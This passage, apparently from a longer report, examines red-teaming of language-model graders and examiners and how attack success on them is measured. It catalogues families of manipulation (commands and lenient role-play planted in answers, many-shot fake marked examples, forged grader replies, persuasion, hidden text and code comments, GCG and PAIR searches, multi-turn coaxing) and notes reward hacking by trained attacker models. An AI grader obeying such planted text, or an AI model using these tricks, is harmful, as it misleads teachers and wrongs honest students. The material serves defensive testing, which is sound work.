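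The fall from 85% to about 29% may have happened because the unfamiliar goals were harder or because the researchers changed how they checked for success, and the experiment can't separate these two causes. A language model judged success on the familiar goals using generated criteria, while the researchers checked the unfamiliar ones with fixed detection rules from garak, an open-source testing tool. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success.

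On some of the new goals, both the trained and untrained models scored zero because the large model had altered the goal so much while expanding it that the detector no longer checked for what the attacks were trying to achieve. The same could easily happen when testing a grader. If the expansion turned "obtain an undeserved score" into "make the grader praise the answer", the attacks might draw glowing comments from the grader but leave the score at 1.

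None of the 21 goals involved grading, so the study does not show how well such a model would attack a grader. Training improved results on unfamiliar goals only modestly, which suggests that a team should train on the grading goal itself, with the change in score as the reward. But in the study's early experiments, training on one goal with a detector's verdict as the reward typically produced simpler attacks and more *reward hacking*, where a model exploits the success check without achieving the intended goal. The trained models' successful attacks were also slightly less varied, on average, than the untrained model's. A campaign that wants to find many different weaknesses therefore has reason to use both trained and untrained models, alongside human testers.

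### Ordinary submissions, reporting and retesting

Bullwinkel and colleagues test with harmless users as well as hostile ones, because systems also fail people who aren't trying to break them. A grader's defence against malicious instructions can itself cause such failures. A student in a computer security course may quote a malicious instruction because the question asks for an example. Another may give the grader a legitimate instruction, such as a note to disregard a crossed-out paragraph.

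Even a guard model with a low error rate can wrongly flag more honest students than it catches cheats. Suppose 10 of 1,000 submissions contain an attack, and the guard model detects 9 of them but also flags 2% of the honest ones. It will flag about 20 honest students, more than twice the number of attackers it catches. The campaign should therefore run a large set of ordinary work through the grader with the defence on and off, including weak answers and answers by second-language writers. For a related reason, Challen and Zilles included five honest simulated students alongside six hostile ones, to check that the examiner also gave fair grades.

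Testers also need to run the grader more than once on each answer. OWASP warns that normal variation in a model's output makes successful attacks hard to identify, and it calls for statistical thresholds instead of pass or fail. If the seasons answer gets a 1 on most runs and a 2 on a few, a single 2 after an attack doesn't show that the attack worked. Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times when it tested an image generator for gender bias. Testers can likewise submit the clean and attacked versions of an answer to a grader many times each.

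Some findings will need a policy decision before anyone can fix the problem. After a campaign, OpenAI checks whether an existing policy covers each example and, if not, decides whether to write a new one. A school might have rules against hidden instructions but none about a student who restates the rubric in the opening sentence. Teachers would have to decide whether that is cheating, poor style or good exam technique.

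The report also needs a restricted version. Ahmad and colleagues warn that publicising a little-known attack can help people misuse it. This warning applies especially to a universal attack on a grader, because a student could copy it from the report into an answer. The builder needs the exact text, but a public summary can describe just the weakness and its effect.

OpenAI reuses its testers' findings in later automated tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' and used a classifier to check how the system handled them. The builder of a grader can likewise save honest answers and answers containing attacks, then rerun them after every change. Challen and Zilles found this useful in the middle of a semester, when their examiner misgraded the weaker honest personas after a change to its prompts. The saved tests caught the error before it reached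 students.

Microsoft repeated the cycle of attack and repair several times for its Phi-3 models. When testing a grader, each round needs new attacks, because a grader trained or instructed to resist every saved example can still be vulnerable to a reworded one.

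## The families of attack

A reworded attack often works the same way as the original, so testers need to sort attacks by how they work as well as by their wording. Al Masoud and colleagues first sort attacks by timing. An attacker can corrupt a language-model judge before anyone uses it, by poisoning its training data or editing its rubric, or manipulate it later through the material it judges. Students can rarely alter the training data or rubric, so they usually have to put the attack in the submission or, with an examiner, in the conversation.

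The table sorts these attacks into seven families. Orders, false context, persuasion and imitated quality are kinds of content. Concealment is a way of delivering that content, search is a way of composing it, and conversation is a channel for it, so one attack can belong to several families.

| Family | What it acts on | Access the attacker needs | Related chatbot attack | Would a human reader notice? |
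|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Orders to the grader** | The grader's instructions | An answer box | Hand-written jailbreaks | Yes, if the text is visible |
| **False context** | The material that guides the marking | An answer box, often with room for long text | Jailbreaks made of invented examples | Yes |
| **Persuasion** | The grader's leniency | An answer box | Persuasive jailbreaks | Yes, though it may pass for ordinary pleading |
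| **Imitated quality** | The signs of a good answer | An answer box, and for some versions the rubric | None; it continues the tricks used on older scoring software | Often only with subject knowledge |
| **Concealment** | What people and filters can read | A format that carries hidden or encoded text | Jailbreaks in ciphers and other languages | Not always |
| **Searched text** | Whatever raises the score | The inner workings of some model, or many tries at a grader | Automated jailbreak searches | Usually |
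| **Conversation** | The examiner's replies and the transcript | A live exchange | Jailbreaks spread over several turns | Only by reading the whole transcript |

### Orders to the grader

Li and colleagues wrote five instructions by hand, each aimed at a different part of the grading prompt. On the seasons quiz, a student would add one of them to the mistaken explanation about the oval orbit. The simplest is a command to give full marks. Another is a false rubric, in which the criteria have changed and now accept everything. A third redefines the correct answer so that even a blank would match it. A fourth replaces the question with a trivial one and answers that instead. The last casts the grader as a lenient teacher who passes everyone.

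These orders interfere with the marking to different degrees. A model that follows the plain command has to ignore the quality of the answer. A model that accepts the replacement question can mark quite accurately and still return a 4, because the student did answer the trivial question correctly. The lenient role keeps the question and rubric but changes how strictly the model applies the rubric. None of the five mentions the seasons, so a student could use the same text on any exam.

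Li and colleagues label these attacks "DAN", after the "do anything now" jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues, 2025) adapts a larger collection of jailbreaks to graders of student programs. Some of these prompts claim to be part of a research project on grading. Others imitate a hypnotist's relaxation script, supply a reply format with high marks already filled in, or ask the model to simulate a second judge with looser rules. Asking the model to play a lenient role was by far the most successful attack on average.

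In the examples that Sahoo and colleagues print, the plain order, the research pretext and the role-play all contain almost the same sentence, which claims that the code is correct and demands full marks. If the role-play version works better, the role is probably responsible, since the demand is the same.

Where an instruction is planted also affects how well it works. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that role-play text worked better at the end of the whole grading prompt than directly beside the student's answer. A student can write only in the answer field, so the template determines how close to the end an instruction can be. In the seasons prompt, the reference answer and rubric follow the student's answer, so a student can't plant an instruction at the end, where it would be strongest.

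### False context

A false-context attack adds text to the submission that the model treats as if the teacher had supplied it. This text doesn't need to contain a command. For example, the student might add an invented reference answer that repeats the mistake about the orbit. The grader would then have two reference answers, and the student's explanation would match the invented one.

A larger version exploits *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. Teachers use this ability when they include a few marked answers to show a grader how strict to be. In *many-shot jailbreaking*, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024, the attacker fills a prompt with many invented examples of a model breaking its rules. The examples gradually shift the model towards breaking its rules too.

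Li and colleagues adapted this to grading with 32 invented examples, each with a question, an answer, and a full mark with an approving explanation. One example pairs a blank answer with an explanation that praises technical details a good answer would have contained. They argue that the number of examples matters more than their individual quality. If the seasons answer follows many bad answers that received full marks, giving it a 4 continues the pattern. This method was the strongest of their three overall, and it often succeeded against a model that resisted most of their other attacks.

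The attacker doesn't need to know the question or the rubric, but does need room for a long answer. A student could paste 32 marked examples into a homework platform that doesn't limit answer length. In a supervised exam, the student would have to memorise and type them all, so the attack hardly fits the exam setting that Li and colleagues include in their threat model. A few examples would be easier to enter, and Li, Zhou and colleagues tested versions with one, three and five.

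False context can also include a forged reply from the grader. The submission imitates the end of the student's answer and the start of the grader's response, so the model continues a favourable verdict that it did not write. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested Virtual Context, a chatbot attack of this type that uses the special markers separating a user's text from a model's. Stripping those markers from submissions would block that version, but not an imitation in ordinary words.

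A teacher who opened the paper would notice any of these, since students do not normally mark their own answers or invent other people's.

### Persuasion

Persuasion argues for a higher grade without changing the grader's instructions. Sahoo and colleagues use four kinds, all from earlier work by Zeng and colleagues on persuading chatbots to drop their restrictions. *Information-based* persuasion offers supposed evidence, such as a claim that a program passed all its tests. *Norm-based* persuasion appeals to what graders usually do. *Commitment-based* persuasion starts with a small concession and builds on it to request more. *Relationship-based* persuasion relies on compliments and shared goals.

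The student with the wrong answer about the seasons could claim that the teacher had already approved it, or that teachers normally give credit for effort. To exploit commitment, the student could start from the 1 point the rubric gives for a true fact about the orbit and argue for more. In a blog post about testing a quiz grader, the grader's builder at mpt.solutions adds a plea for sympathy, in which the student claims they will lose a scholarship if the grader fails the answer.

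These appeals resemble known biases in language-model judges. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, Ye and colleagues looked for twelve biases by making controlled changes to the responses being judged. The twelve include authority, sentiment and the bandwagon effect, in which being told that most people agree influences the verdict. An appeal to authority can therefore affect a grader that would ignore a direct command.

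False evidence is most useful to an attacker when the grader can't check it. A claim that all tests passed should have no effect if software runs the tests and supplies the results, but it may influence a model that judges a program only by reading it. Even then, it may not raise the mark. In the experiments by Sahoo and colleagues, programs with information-based persuasion scored below their reference marks on average for all six models. This doesn't prove that the claims backfired, because a strict grader might have given the same programs low marks without the claims.

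Some attacks plead with the grader for leniency. Any teacher would recognize such a plea, but might not consider it an attack. Students were writing apologies and pleas on exam papers long before language models marked them. A false claim that a professor approved the answer is easier to punish than an honest plea.

### Content that imitates quality

Some answers only look good, as BABEL's essays did. A language model can follow much more of an answer's meaning than e-rater could, but it may still rely on superficial signs of quality. These imitations are meant to change how the model assesses the text, so they have no close analogue in chatbot jailbreaks, which are meant to change what a chatbot will do.

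One method is to restate the rubric in the answer. The attacker writes that the answer identifies the cause and explains the effects, but never names a cause or an effect. A post on mpt.solutions calls this the subtlest of its six attack types, and it was the only one that fooled the cheaper of the two models tested.

The effectiveness of restating the rubric depends on what the rubric contains. The seasons rubric lists the tilt, the more direct sunlight and the longer days, so a student who copied it would give the correct answer. The teacher might object to the copying, but the score of 4 would match the content. A rubric that requires only "the correct cause with two effects" is safer to publish in the sense that it doesn't reveal the answer. But a student can repeat it without knowing any astronomy, and giving credit for that repetition is a clear grading error.

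A student can pad an answer without knowing the rubric. The student repeats the orbit explanation in several forms and surrounds it with true but irrelevant facts about the planets. Ye and colleagues include a preference for longer responses in their list of biases, and a grader with that bias would reward the extra length even though the explanation is no better.

In confident invention, the student confidently states made-up details. The student could give an exact figure for how much closer the Earth comes to the Sun in July, or cite a study that doesn't exist. A capable model can probably recognize the July claim as false, since the Earth is farthest from the Sun then, and the reference answer is further evidence against it. Invented results in a research paper are harder to catch because the grader has nothing to compare them with.

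A very short submission can imitate quality too. Zhao and colleagues, as summarised by Al Masoud and colleagues, found that some judges accept a phrase that announces a solution but gives none, and sometimes even a single punctuation mark. They attribute this to judges solving the problem themselves instead of assessing the response. The tendency was stronger in larger models. If their explanation is right, a grader might give the seasons answer credit for reasoning that the grader supplied.

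A human reader would immediately reject an empty solution and would probably recognise an answer that restates the rubric. Padding and confidently stated fabrications are harder to spot, especially for a teacher checking a large pile of papers against marks the grader has already suggested.

### Concealment

An attacker may need to hide text from a person, a guard model or both. These goals call for different methods, and a method that works against one may fail against the other.

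Invisible text hides an attack from people. A student could submit the seasons answer as a document with an extra sentence in the same colour as the page. The teacher sees only the answer, but software that extracts the document's text may pass the hidden sentence to the grader. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, but the software that processes the file has to preserve the hidden text. A grader that works from an image of the page would probably never receive it, and a plain answer box gives the student no control over colour.

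Attackers can also hide instructions in markup, the code that tells software how to display a page. The formatting attack in the post by mpt.solutions makes instructions appear to come from the quiz page instead of the student. It is also a false-context attack because it disguises who wrote the text as well as the text itself.

An attacker can also put an instruction to the grader in a comment in the program code. The computer ignores comments when it runs the program, so the test results don't change, but a language model that reads the source code receives the comment too. Most of the attacks that Sahoo and colleagues illustrate use this method. A teacher would see the comment on opening the file, but not from the test results alone.

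Other languages and ciphers are mainly useful against filters. Sahoo and colleagues include an order in a language other than English, one in a simple code that the grader has to decode, and one split into harmless-looking fragments that the grader puts back together. Jailbreaks use similar methods to hide forbidden requests from safety training. A teacher might notice these methods more readily than an order in plain English, because a line of coded letters would look out of place in an answer about the seasons.

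Some methods of concealment, such as the emoji attack, transfer poorly to grading. In the original attack, Wei and colleagues had a chatbot insert emojis into its own harmful output. The emojis split words into unusual tokens, which made the harmful content harder for a safety judge to recognise. A student's wrong answer contains no forbidden words to disguise, so there is no obvious reason why emojis alone would raise its score, though they might hide a planted instruction from a guard model.

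Li, Zhou and colleagues use "camouflage" differently. They say an attack has good camouflage if the grader's overall accuracy is nearly the same before and after it, even though individual verdicts have changed. An attacker can achieve this by making some correct answers fail while some wrong answers pass. Such an attack would fool a school that monitored only average accuracy, but a student who wants a higher mark has no reason to make correct answers fail. An attack can also meet this definition when the text it adds is visible.

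### Searched text

A program can search for text that people would not think of. The two best-known search methods were developed for jailbreaking and need very different levels of access to a model.

*Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, adds a string of tokens to a request and adjusts it until the model is likely to begin its reply in a chosen way. Write *P* for the prompt, *x* for the added string and *t* for the desired reply. The search tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

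*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*t* | *P* + *x*)

Here *p*(*t* | *P* + *x*) is the probability that the model produces *t* after reading the prompt with the added string. The logarithm turns this probability into a penalty that falls as the desired reply becomes more likely. The program uses the model's gradients to identify promising token changes in *x* and keeps the changes that reduce the penalty. To find a universal string, it adds up the penalties over many prompts.

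For a jailbreak, Zou and colleagues set *t* to an opening phrase that agrees to the request. They did not use a complete harmful answer, because many different answers would serve the attacker and each would suit only one request. Choosing *t* is simpler for a grader, because the desired reply to the seasons prompt begins with the number 4 and the same *t* would suit every other question marked out of 4. A grader that explains its reasoning before giving a score would be harder to attack, because the score comes after text the attacker can't predict.

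A student can calculate gradients only for an openly published model, so to attack a commercial one, they need a string found on an open model to work there too. Evidence on this is mixed. Zou and colleagues searched on several open models at once and reported success against commercial chatbots. Chao, Robey and colleagues reported in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) that GCG strings found on one open model worked 57% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 4% of the time on GPT-4.

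Li, Zhou and colleagues used GCG on graders, attaching the resulting string to the end of the complete grading prompt, where a student cannot write. Their experiments took at least 300 hours on a cluster with 32 specialist processors. The results are therefore better evidence of weaknesses in the models than of what a student could do in an exam.

Some searches produce more practical text. Al Masoud and colleagues describe work by Raina and colleagues, who used a small open model to find phrases of as few as four words that raised scores on larger models. A candidate could memorise such a phrase. JudgeDeceiver, by Shi and colleagues, attacks judges that choose the best of several responses. The researchers penalised unnatural text during the search and tried to make the attack work wherever the response appears in the list. A teacher would notice a GCG string, which usually looks like gibberish,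 but might miss a short phrase or a natural-sounding sentence on a quick look.

PAIR, the write-and-revise method that Li and colleagues adapted to graders, comes from Chao and colleagues and is short for *Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement*. It needs only the ability to send text to a model and read its replies. After each failed attempt, the attacking model also receives a judge's verdict. The goal is to find a prompt *x* for which

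*J*(*x*, *R*) = 1

where *R* is the target's reply to *x* and *J* is the judge, which returns 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise. Chao and colleagues allowed at most 90 tries per goal, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. The target starts afresh each time, while the attacking model remembers the earlier attempts.

Li and colleagues used score gains in place of *J*, but the attack was weaker and less consistent than their hand-written orders. A chatbot's refusal often includes a reason, whereas a score of 1 for the seasons answer does not show whether the grader noticed the attack, misunderstood it or ignored it, so the attacking model has little information for improving its next attempt. A homework platform that shows students the grader's explanation may supply some of the missing information.

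PAIR produces readable text, much of which belongs to the other families. Chao and colleagues start their attacking model with a logical appeal, endorsement by an authority or role-play. Li and colleagues forbid their attacking model to answer the question but allow it to target the rubric, the reference answer, the question or the grader's role. The search therefore often produces a better-worded order or appeal, which a teacher would recognise as easily as a hand-written one.

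Attacks can also combine text found by automated search with padding. Al Masoud and colleagues report a test of PAI-Judge, a commercial product from Alibaba, in which ordinary attacks failed but PAIR text followed by a long irrelevant passage succeeded. A campaign that tests each family separately would miss such a weakness.

### Attacks in conversation

An examiner may give hints as well as ask questions. The candidate doesn't need to know anything about the model or the rubric, because each reply provides new information.

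In one attack, the candidate extracts the answer from the examiner and repeats it. Suppose the examiner asks why July is warmer and the candidate claims to be stuck. The examiner asks whether the candidate has considered the Earth's axis. The candidate replies that the axis is tilted, asks whether that affects the sunlight, and turns the examiner's next reply into a full explanation. The transcript now contains a correct answer in the candidate's words, although the examiner supplied every important part. A grader that checks only whether the candidate mentioned the tilt and its two effects would award a 4.

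Removing the reference answer from the examiner's prompt would not solve this problem for the seasons question, because almost any language model can answer it without one. The examiner would have to limit its hints, or the grader would have to consider who introduced each idea. In the most similar attack on chatbots, the attacker tries to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, but here the candidate wants subject knowledge that a tutor would be right to share.

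A candidate can also derail the exam by changing the subject, disputing the wording of a question or asking for repeated clarification. This uses up turns without exposing what the candidate doesn't know. How well it works depends on the scoring rules. It gains the candidate little if the examiner gives no marks for missing evidence, but an examiner that must estimate a level from a short conversation may assume the candidate knows more than they have shown.

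Social engineering persuades the examiner over several turns. The candidate might get the examiner to agree that objects closer to a heat source receive more heat, and then that the Earth's distance from the Sun changes during the year. Both statements are true. The candidate then argues that the explanation about July must be at least half right. Commitment-based persuasion suits conversation better than a written answer, where the attacker must fit every step into one text and can't adjust to the grader's reactions.

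When a candidate manipulates the examiner over several messages, the pattern appears in the full transcript, but a single message often looks like it came from a confused, anxious or argumentative student. A guard model that checks messages one at a time could therefore miss it. Even a careful reader of the full transcript may be unable to tell manipulation from honest behavior, because an honest student may also ask for a hint and learn from it during the exam.

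Researchers have tested these attacks less than the written ones, although the simulated students of Challen and Zilles are an exception. Sahoo and colleagues say they did not cover attacks over several turns.

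## How success is measured

Studies of these attacks define success in several ways, and the same scores can give very different results depending on the definition. Suppose a tester adds the same attack text to five answers, each graded from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Clean score | Attacked score | Rise | Above 15% of the scale? | Result at a pass mark of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 3 | 1 | No | Fails both times |
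| **B** | 3 | 3 | 0 | No | Fails both times |
| **C** | 4 | 4 | 0 | No | Fails both times |
| **D** | 6 | 7 | 1 | No | Passes both times |
| **E** | 8 | 10 | 2 | Yes | Passes both times |

The attack raised 60% of the scores, but only 20% of them by more than 15% of the scale, and it moved no student from a fail to a pass.

### Counting and averaging the gains

Li and colleagues count any rise over the clean score as a success. If *s*ᵢ is the clean score of answer *i*, *s*′ᵢ is its attacked score and *N* is the number of answers, their *attack success rate* (ASR) is

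ASR = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*s*′ᵢ > *s*ᵢ]

The term **1**[…] equals 1 when the score rises and 0 when it doesn't. This definition matches what the student wants, but a one-point gain counts the same as a nine-point gain, and a drop counts the same as no change.

Li and colleagues therefore also report the *average score improvement* (ASI), which expresses score inflation as a share of the scale:

ASI = (1/*N*) Σ (*s*′ᵢ − *s*ᵢ) / *m*ᵢ

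Here *m*ᵢ is the length of the scale for that question, so one point out of 3 counts for more than one point out of 10. The five answers gain four points in total, an average of 0.8 points, or 8% of the scale. The ASI would also be 8% if answer A rose by four points and the others stayed the same, but the ASR would be only 20%. Reporting both figures shows whether an attack helps many students a little or a few students a lot.

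Both figures depend on which answers the testers choose. An answer that already has full marks can't score any higher, so it counts as a failed attack however vulnerable the grader is. Sahoo and colleagues deliberately chose incorrect programs, whose scores have more room to rise than those of an ordinary mix of student work.

### Thresholds, severity and changed results

Sahoo and colleagues count a success only when the attacked score exceeds the program's true mark, which a human grader assigns using the rubric, by more than 15%. This threshold excludes small differences, but their wording is ambiguous. If 15% means 15 marks on their 100-mark scale, the equivalent threshold for the five answers is 1.5 points, and only E passes. If it means 15% of the true mark, and the clean scores are the true marks, then A, D and E all pass, since even D's one-point gain is about 17%. The success rate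 is 20% under the first interpretation and 60% under the second.

A threshold also has little effect on a short scale. The seasons quiz is scored from 0 to 4, so any rise in a single score is at least 25% of the scale and exceeds the 15% threshold.

Sahoo and colleagues combine frequency and size in a *misgrading severity* score:

severity = success rate × average inflation / *S*ₘₐₓ

The published results fit a value of 10 for *S*ₘₐₓ, although the symbol suggests the highest possible mark, 100. For example, role-play succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash on 90.98% of programs, with an average inflation of 64.81 marks. Multiplying these and dividing by 10 gives the reported severity of 5.90. An attack that always succeeds and always adds 100 marks would therefore have the maximum severity, 10. If we treat the clean scores as the true marks and stretch the scale to 100, the severity for the five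 answers is 0.2 × 8 / 10 = 0.16.

This formula has two weaknesses. Sahoo and colleagues describe passing a wrong program as a severe error, but the formula doesn't include a pass mark. When the average inflation is negative, the formula also gives an attack a lower severity the more often it succeeds. For example, an attack that leaves marks 5 points too low on average has a severity of −0.1 if it succeeds on 20% of programs and −0.2 if it succeeds on 40%.

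If the result is a pass or a fail, a tester can count changed results directly. For a pass mark *p*, the share of failing answers that an attack turns into passes is

(number with *s*ᵢ < *p* ≤ *s*′ᵢ) / (number with *s*ᵢ < *p*)

At a pass mark of 5, the attack makes none of the three failing answers pass. At 7, it makes one of the four pass, D, and at 3, it makes the only failing answer, A, pass. A school can therefore learn little from a vendor's test that used a different pass mark. When candidates compete for places, the equivalent test is to attack one submission at a time and see whether it overtakes honest ones. If the tester attacks them all together, the order may hardly change. With the five answers, the only change is that A ties with B.

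The graders in the GradingAttack study return only "correct" or "incorrect", so any change in a grade reverses the result. Li, Zhou and colleagues report how many answers move from "incorrect" to "correct", but they define the success rate as the share of replies that contain the verdict the attacker wanted. A wrong answer that the grader already marked "correct" before the attack would therefore count as a success, even if the attack had no effect.

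These differences make published success rates hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Its main example is jailbreaking, but the five answers show the same problem in grading, where one team could report 60% and another 20% for the same attack on the same grader.

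### The clean score and random variation

The clean score is the natural baseline for an attack that leaves the answer unchanged, but it can vary from run to run. In *PReMISE*, a study of the rubrics that language-model judges use, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had one model compare each pair of responses five times. The five verdicts were not unanimous for 14% to 38% of pairs, depending on the rubric. The model was choosing between responses rather than marking them, so a grader's scores may vary more or less than this.

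Suppose the seasons answer gets a 1 on 80% of runs and a 2 on the other 20%. A tester grades it once, adds a text that has no effect and grades it again. The score appears to rise whenever the clean run gives a 1 and the attacked run gives a 2, which happens with probability

0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

Over many answers like this one, the useless text would have an ASR of about 16%. Its ASI would be close to zero, because the score would fall as often as it rose.

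Repeating the runs can make this worse. If the tester averages five clean runs and five attacked runs before comparing them, the averages seldom match exactly, so counting any increase as a success gives a false success rate of about 34%. A threshold of 15%, or 0.6 points on this scale, solves the problem when scores are averaged, because chance alone would push the attacked average that far above the clean one only about 0.2% of the time. The threshold doesn't help with single runs, because a chance rise is always a whole point.

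Li and colleagues graded each answer five times and reported average performance. Their description doesn't make clear whether they averaged the scores before comparing them or averaged five separate success rates, and random variation affects the two results by different amounts. But it can't explain their highest success rates. If a text has no effect, the score is as likely to fall as to rise, so the expected attack success rate (ASR) can't exceed 50%.

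Testers can use the same symmetry as a simple check by reporting falls as well as rises. Among the five answers, three scores rose and none fell. If the text did nothing and each change were equally likely to go either way, three changes would all be rises one time in eight, so this small test is weak evidence. Li and colleagues applied a related method, Student's *t*-test, to the average improvement. It estimates how likely a change that large would be if the attack had no real effect on the average.

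Selecting the best-scoring attack from many also tends to overstate how well that attack works. If a campaign tries 20 useless texts on 50 answers each, and every text has the 16% false success rate from the single-run example, the luckiest will typically appear to succeed on about a quarter of the answers. A tester who picks the best text should test it again on new answers, as Li and colleagues did with the text their automated attacker produced.

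### Harmless text and human marks

A tester can reduce random variation by setting the model's *temperature* to zero, as Li, Zhou and colleagues did. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's replies. But the attacked submission is still a different text from the clean one, so even a grader that always gives the same score to the same text might score it differently because it is longer or ends with an irrelevant sentence.

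To measure this effect, the tester can add harmless text of about the same length in the same place. Suppose a neutral sentence changes the five scores from 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 to 2, 4, 4, 6 and 8. One score in five has risen, so the harmless text has an ASR of 20% and an ASI of 2%. The attack's ASR of 60% and ASI of 8% are 40 and 6 percentage points higher. If the attack is a plain order, the harmless text could be a sentence of the same length about the weather. If the attack is 32 invented examples of generous marking, the harmless text could be 32 examples with honest marks. A difference between the two results would then come from the false marks, not from the amount of text.

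None of the success formulas in these grading studies subtracts such a control. This omission matters little if an attack raises nearly every score, but it could change the conclusion if the attack raises 10% or 20% of scores.

Comparing the attacked score with a human mark measures something else, which is how far the final score is from the one the answer deserves. If *h*ᵢ is the human mark, the difference has two parts:

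*s*′ᵢ − *h*ᵢ = (*s*′ᵢ − *s*ᵢ) + (*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)

The attack causes only the change from the clean score, *s*′ᵢ − *s*ᵢ. The other part, *s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ, is the grader's ordinary leniency or strictness.

Suppose a teacher gives five answers the marks 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6. The grader's clean scores are 1.6 points higher on average, and the attack adds 0.8. Measured against the teacher's marks, the inflation is 2.4 points and the success rate is 80%, because four of the five attacked scores exceed the teacher's mark by more than 15% of the scale. But three of the five clean scores also exceed it by that much, so a tester who used only the human marks would report 60% success for an attack that added no text. With a strict grader, the error is reversed, because a real attack may only raise the scores to the teacher's level and seem to have failed.

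Sahoo and colleagues use this human baseline for both the success rate and score inflation. Averaged over the six models, seven of their 17 attack types succeed on 21% to 24% of programs, yet the average mark under these attacks is below the true mark. The attacks might have raised some marks and lowered others, or the graders might be slightly strict overall and still overmark about a fifth of programs without any attack. The models also graded the unmodified programs, so comparing those scores with the scores under attack could help separate these explanations.

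Using the clean score as the baseline can also mislead. If the grader unfairly gives a good answer a 3 and an added plea raises it to the 6 it deserves, the attack counts as a success. The grader has responded to something it should have ignored, but the student has not gained an undeserved mark. Readers can see both facts if a report gives the clean score, the attacked score and the human mark for each answer.

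When the attacker rewrites the answer, an expert can mark both versions without knowing which is which. With *h*ᵢ for the original and *h*′ᵢ for the rewritten answer, the undeserved gain is

(*s*′ᵢ − *s*ᵢ) − (*h*′ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)

If a rewrite raises the grader's score for the seasons answer from 1 to 3 and the expert's from 1 to 2, the student earned one of the two points the grader added. Subtracting the expert's change from the grader's leaves the unearned point. Any constant leniency in the grader also cancels out, because it raises the scores of both versions equally.

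### The camouflage attack score

Li, Zhou and colleagues combine the success rate with their idea of camouflage, a nearly unchanged overall accuracy, in a *camouflage attack score* (CAS). Let *k* be the share of its original accuracy that the grader keeps under attack, with an upper limit of 0.99. The score is

CAS = ASR^γ × *k*^(α − 1) × (1 − *k*)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function that here just supplies a constant. Li, Zhou and colleagues set α, β and γ all to 0.5. B(0.5, 0.5) is the number π, so the formula simplifies to

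CAS = √ASR × 1 / (π√(*k*(1 − *k*)))

The part after √ASR is the stealth factor, which should be high when accuracy hardly changes and low when accuracy collapses. The factor is about 3.2 when the grader keeps 99% of its accuracy and 0.64 when it keeps half. But it is also about 3.2 when the grader keeps only 1%, because *k*(1 − *k*) is the same for 0.01 as for 0.99.

In extreme cases, the formula can fall far short of the stated aim. If an attack reverses every verdict of a grader that is right 99% of the time, accuracy drops to 1%, which any check would reveal. But the attack succeeds every time and has a CAS of about 3.2, close to the maximum. Li, Zhou and colleagues recommend attacking correct and incorrect answers together because this gives a higher CAS. Some of that advantage is legitimate, since errors in opposite directions can leave accuracy unchanged, but the formula would also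 give a high score to an attack that produced far too many errors of both kinds.

Dividing each published CAS by the square root of its success rate recovers the stealth factor. For role-play against Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 2.3771 / √0.5521 is 3.2, which matches the formula's upper limit. For role-play against Qwen2.5-14B on Chinese university entrance questions, the factor is 0.70. That would fit a grader that kept either about 71% or about 29% of its accuracy, and the CAS alone can't distinguish the two.

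The flaw probably doesn't overturn the study's finding that strings from the GCG search are better camouflaged than role-play. GCG succeeded less often, and an attack that changes few verdicts can't reduce accuracy much, so GCG's high stealth factors most likely mean that accuracy stayed high. A weak attack can also get a high stealth factor easily, because an attack that does almost nothing is hard to notice. On a set of science questions, GCG succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 7% of the time and had a CAS of 0.86, while role-play succeeded almost every time and had a CAS of only 0.64. Against another model, role-play succeeded on only 0.34% of the entrance questions and still reached a stealth factor of 3.2.

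Changing α from 0.5 to 1 would remove the symmetry, because the factor would then rise steadily with *k*. But overall accuracy would still be a poor measure of whether a school would notice cheating. Every submission in the experiments carried an attack, whereas if only one student in a class of 100 attacks, the class's accuracy can fall by at most one percentage point. To calculate accuracy, a school also needs reliable marks for the same work, and it may have bought the grader so that it wouldn't have to produce them. A more useful test would mix attacked submissions with ordinary ones and count how many of the attacks teachers detect.

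### High scores that a response did not earn

Roy and colleagues needed a different measure because their attackers write responses from scratch, so there is no clean score to compare. They study criteria that a language-model judge applies to other models' replies, such as a rubric that rewards replies for being helpful, factual and clear. A shop's chatbot might state that customers have 60 days to return a product when the policy gives them 30, and the judge might still score the reply highly because it reads well.

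Their test uses three different models. An attacker writes a response intended to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. A judge scores the response from 0 to 10. A *verifier* then labels each high-scoring response as genuine or as an exploit. The last step is necessary because an attacker may fail to cheat and write a good response instead, which deserves its high score. The *verified fool rate* (VFR) counts only the responses that both get a high score and fail the verifier's check:

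VFR = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*J*ᵢ ≥ τ] × *V*ᵢ

*J*ᵢ is the judge's score, τ is the threshold for a high score, and *V*ᵢ is 1 if the verifier finds an exploit and 0 if it doesn't. Roy and colleagues set τ at 7 and used 500 attacks per criterion.

Of the five answers, only D and E score at least 7 under attack. A verifier would probably call E genuine, since it is a good answer that scored 8 without the attack. If the verifier decides that D doesn't deserve a high score, the VFR is 20%. This figure doesn't count the two points that E gained, and it wouldn't count an answer that an attack lifted from 0 to 6. The VFR is therefore better suited to a judge that accepts or rejects responses than to a grader whose every point affects the result.

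The VFR also includes errors caused by ordinary leniency. A judge that gave every bad response at least 7 would have a high VFR even if the attacker's tricks had no effect. Adding bad responses written without any attempt to deceive would show how often the judge gives bad responses such scores without being tricked.

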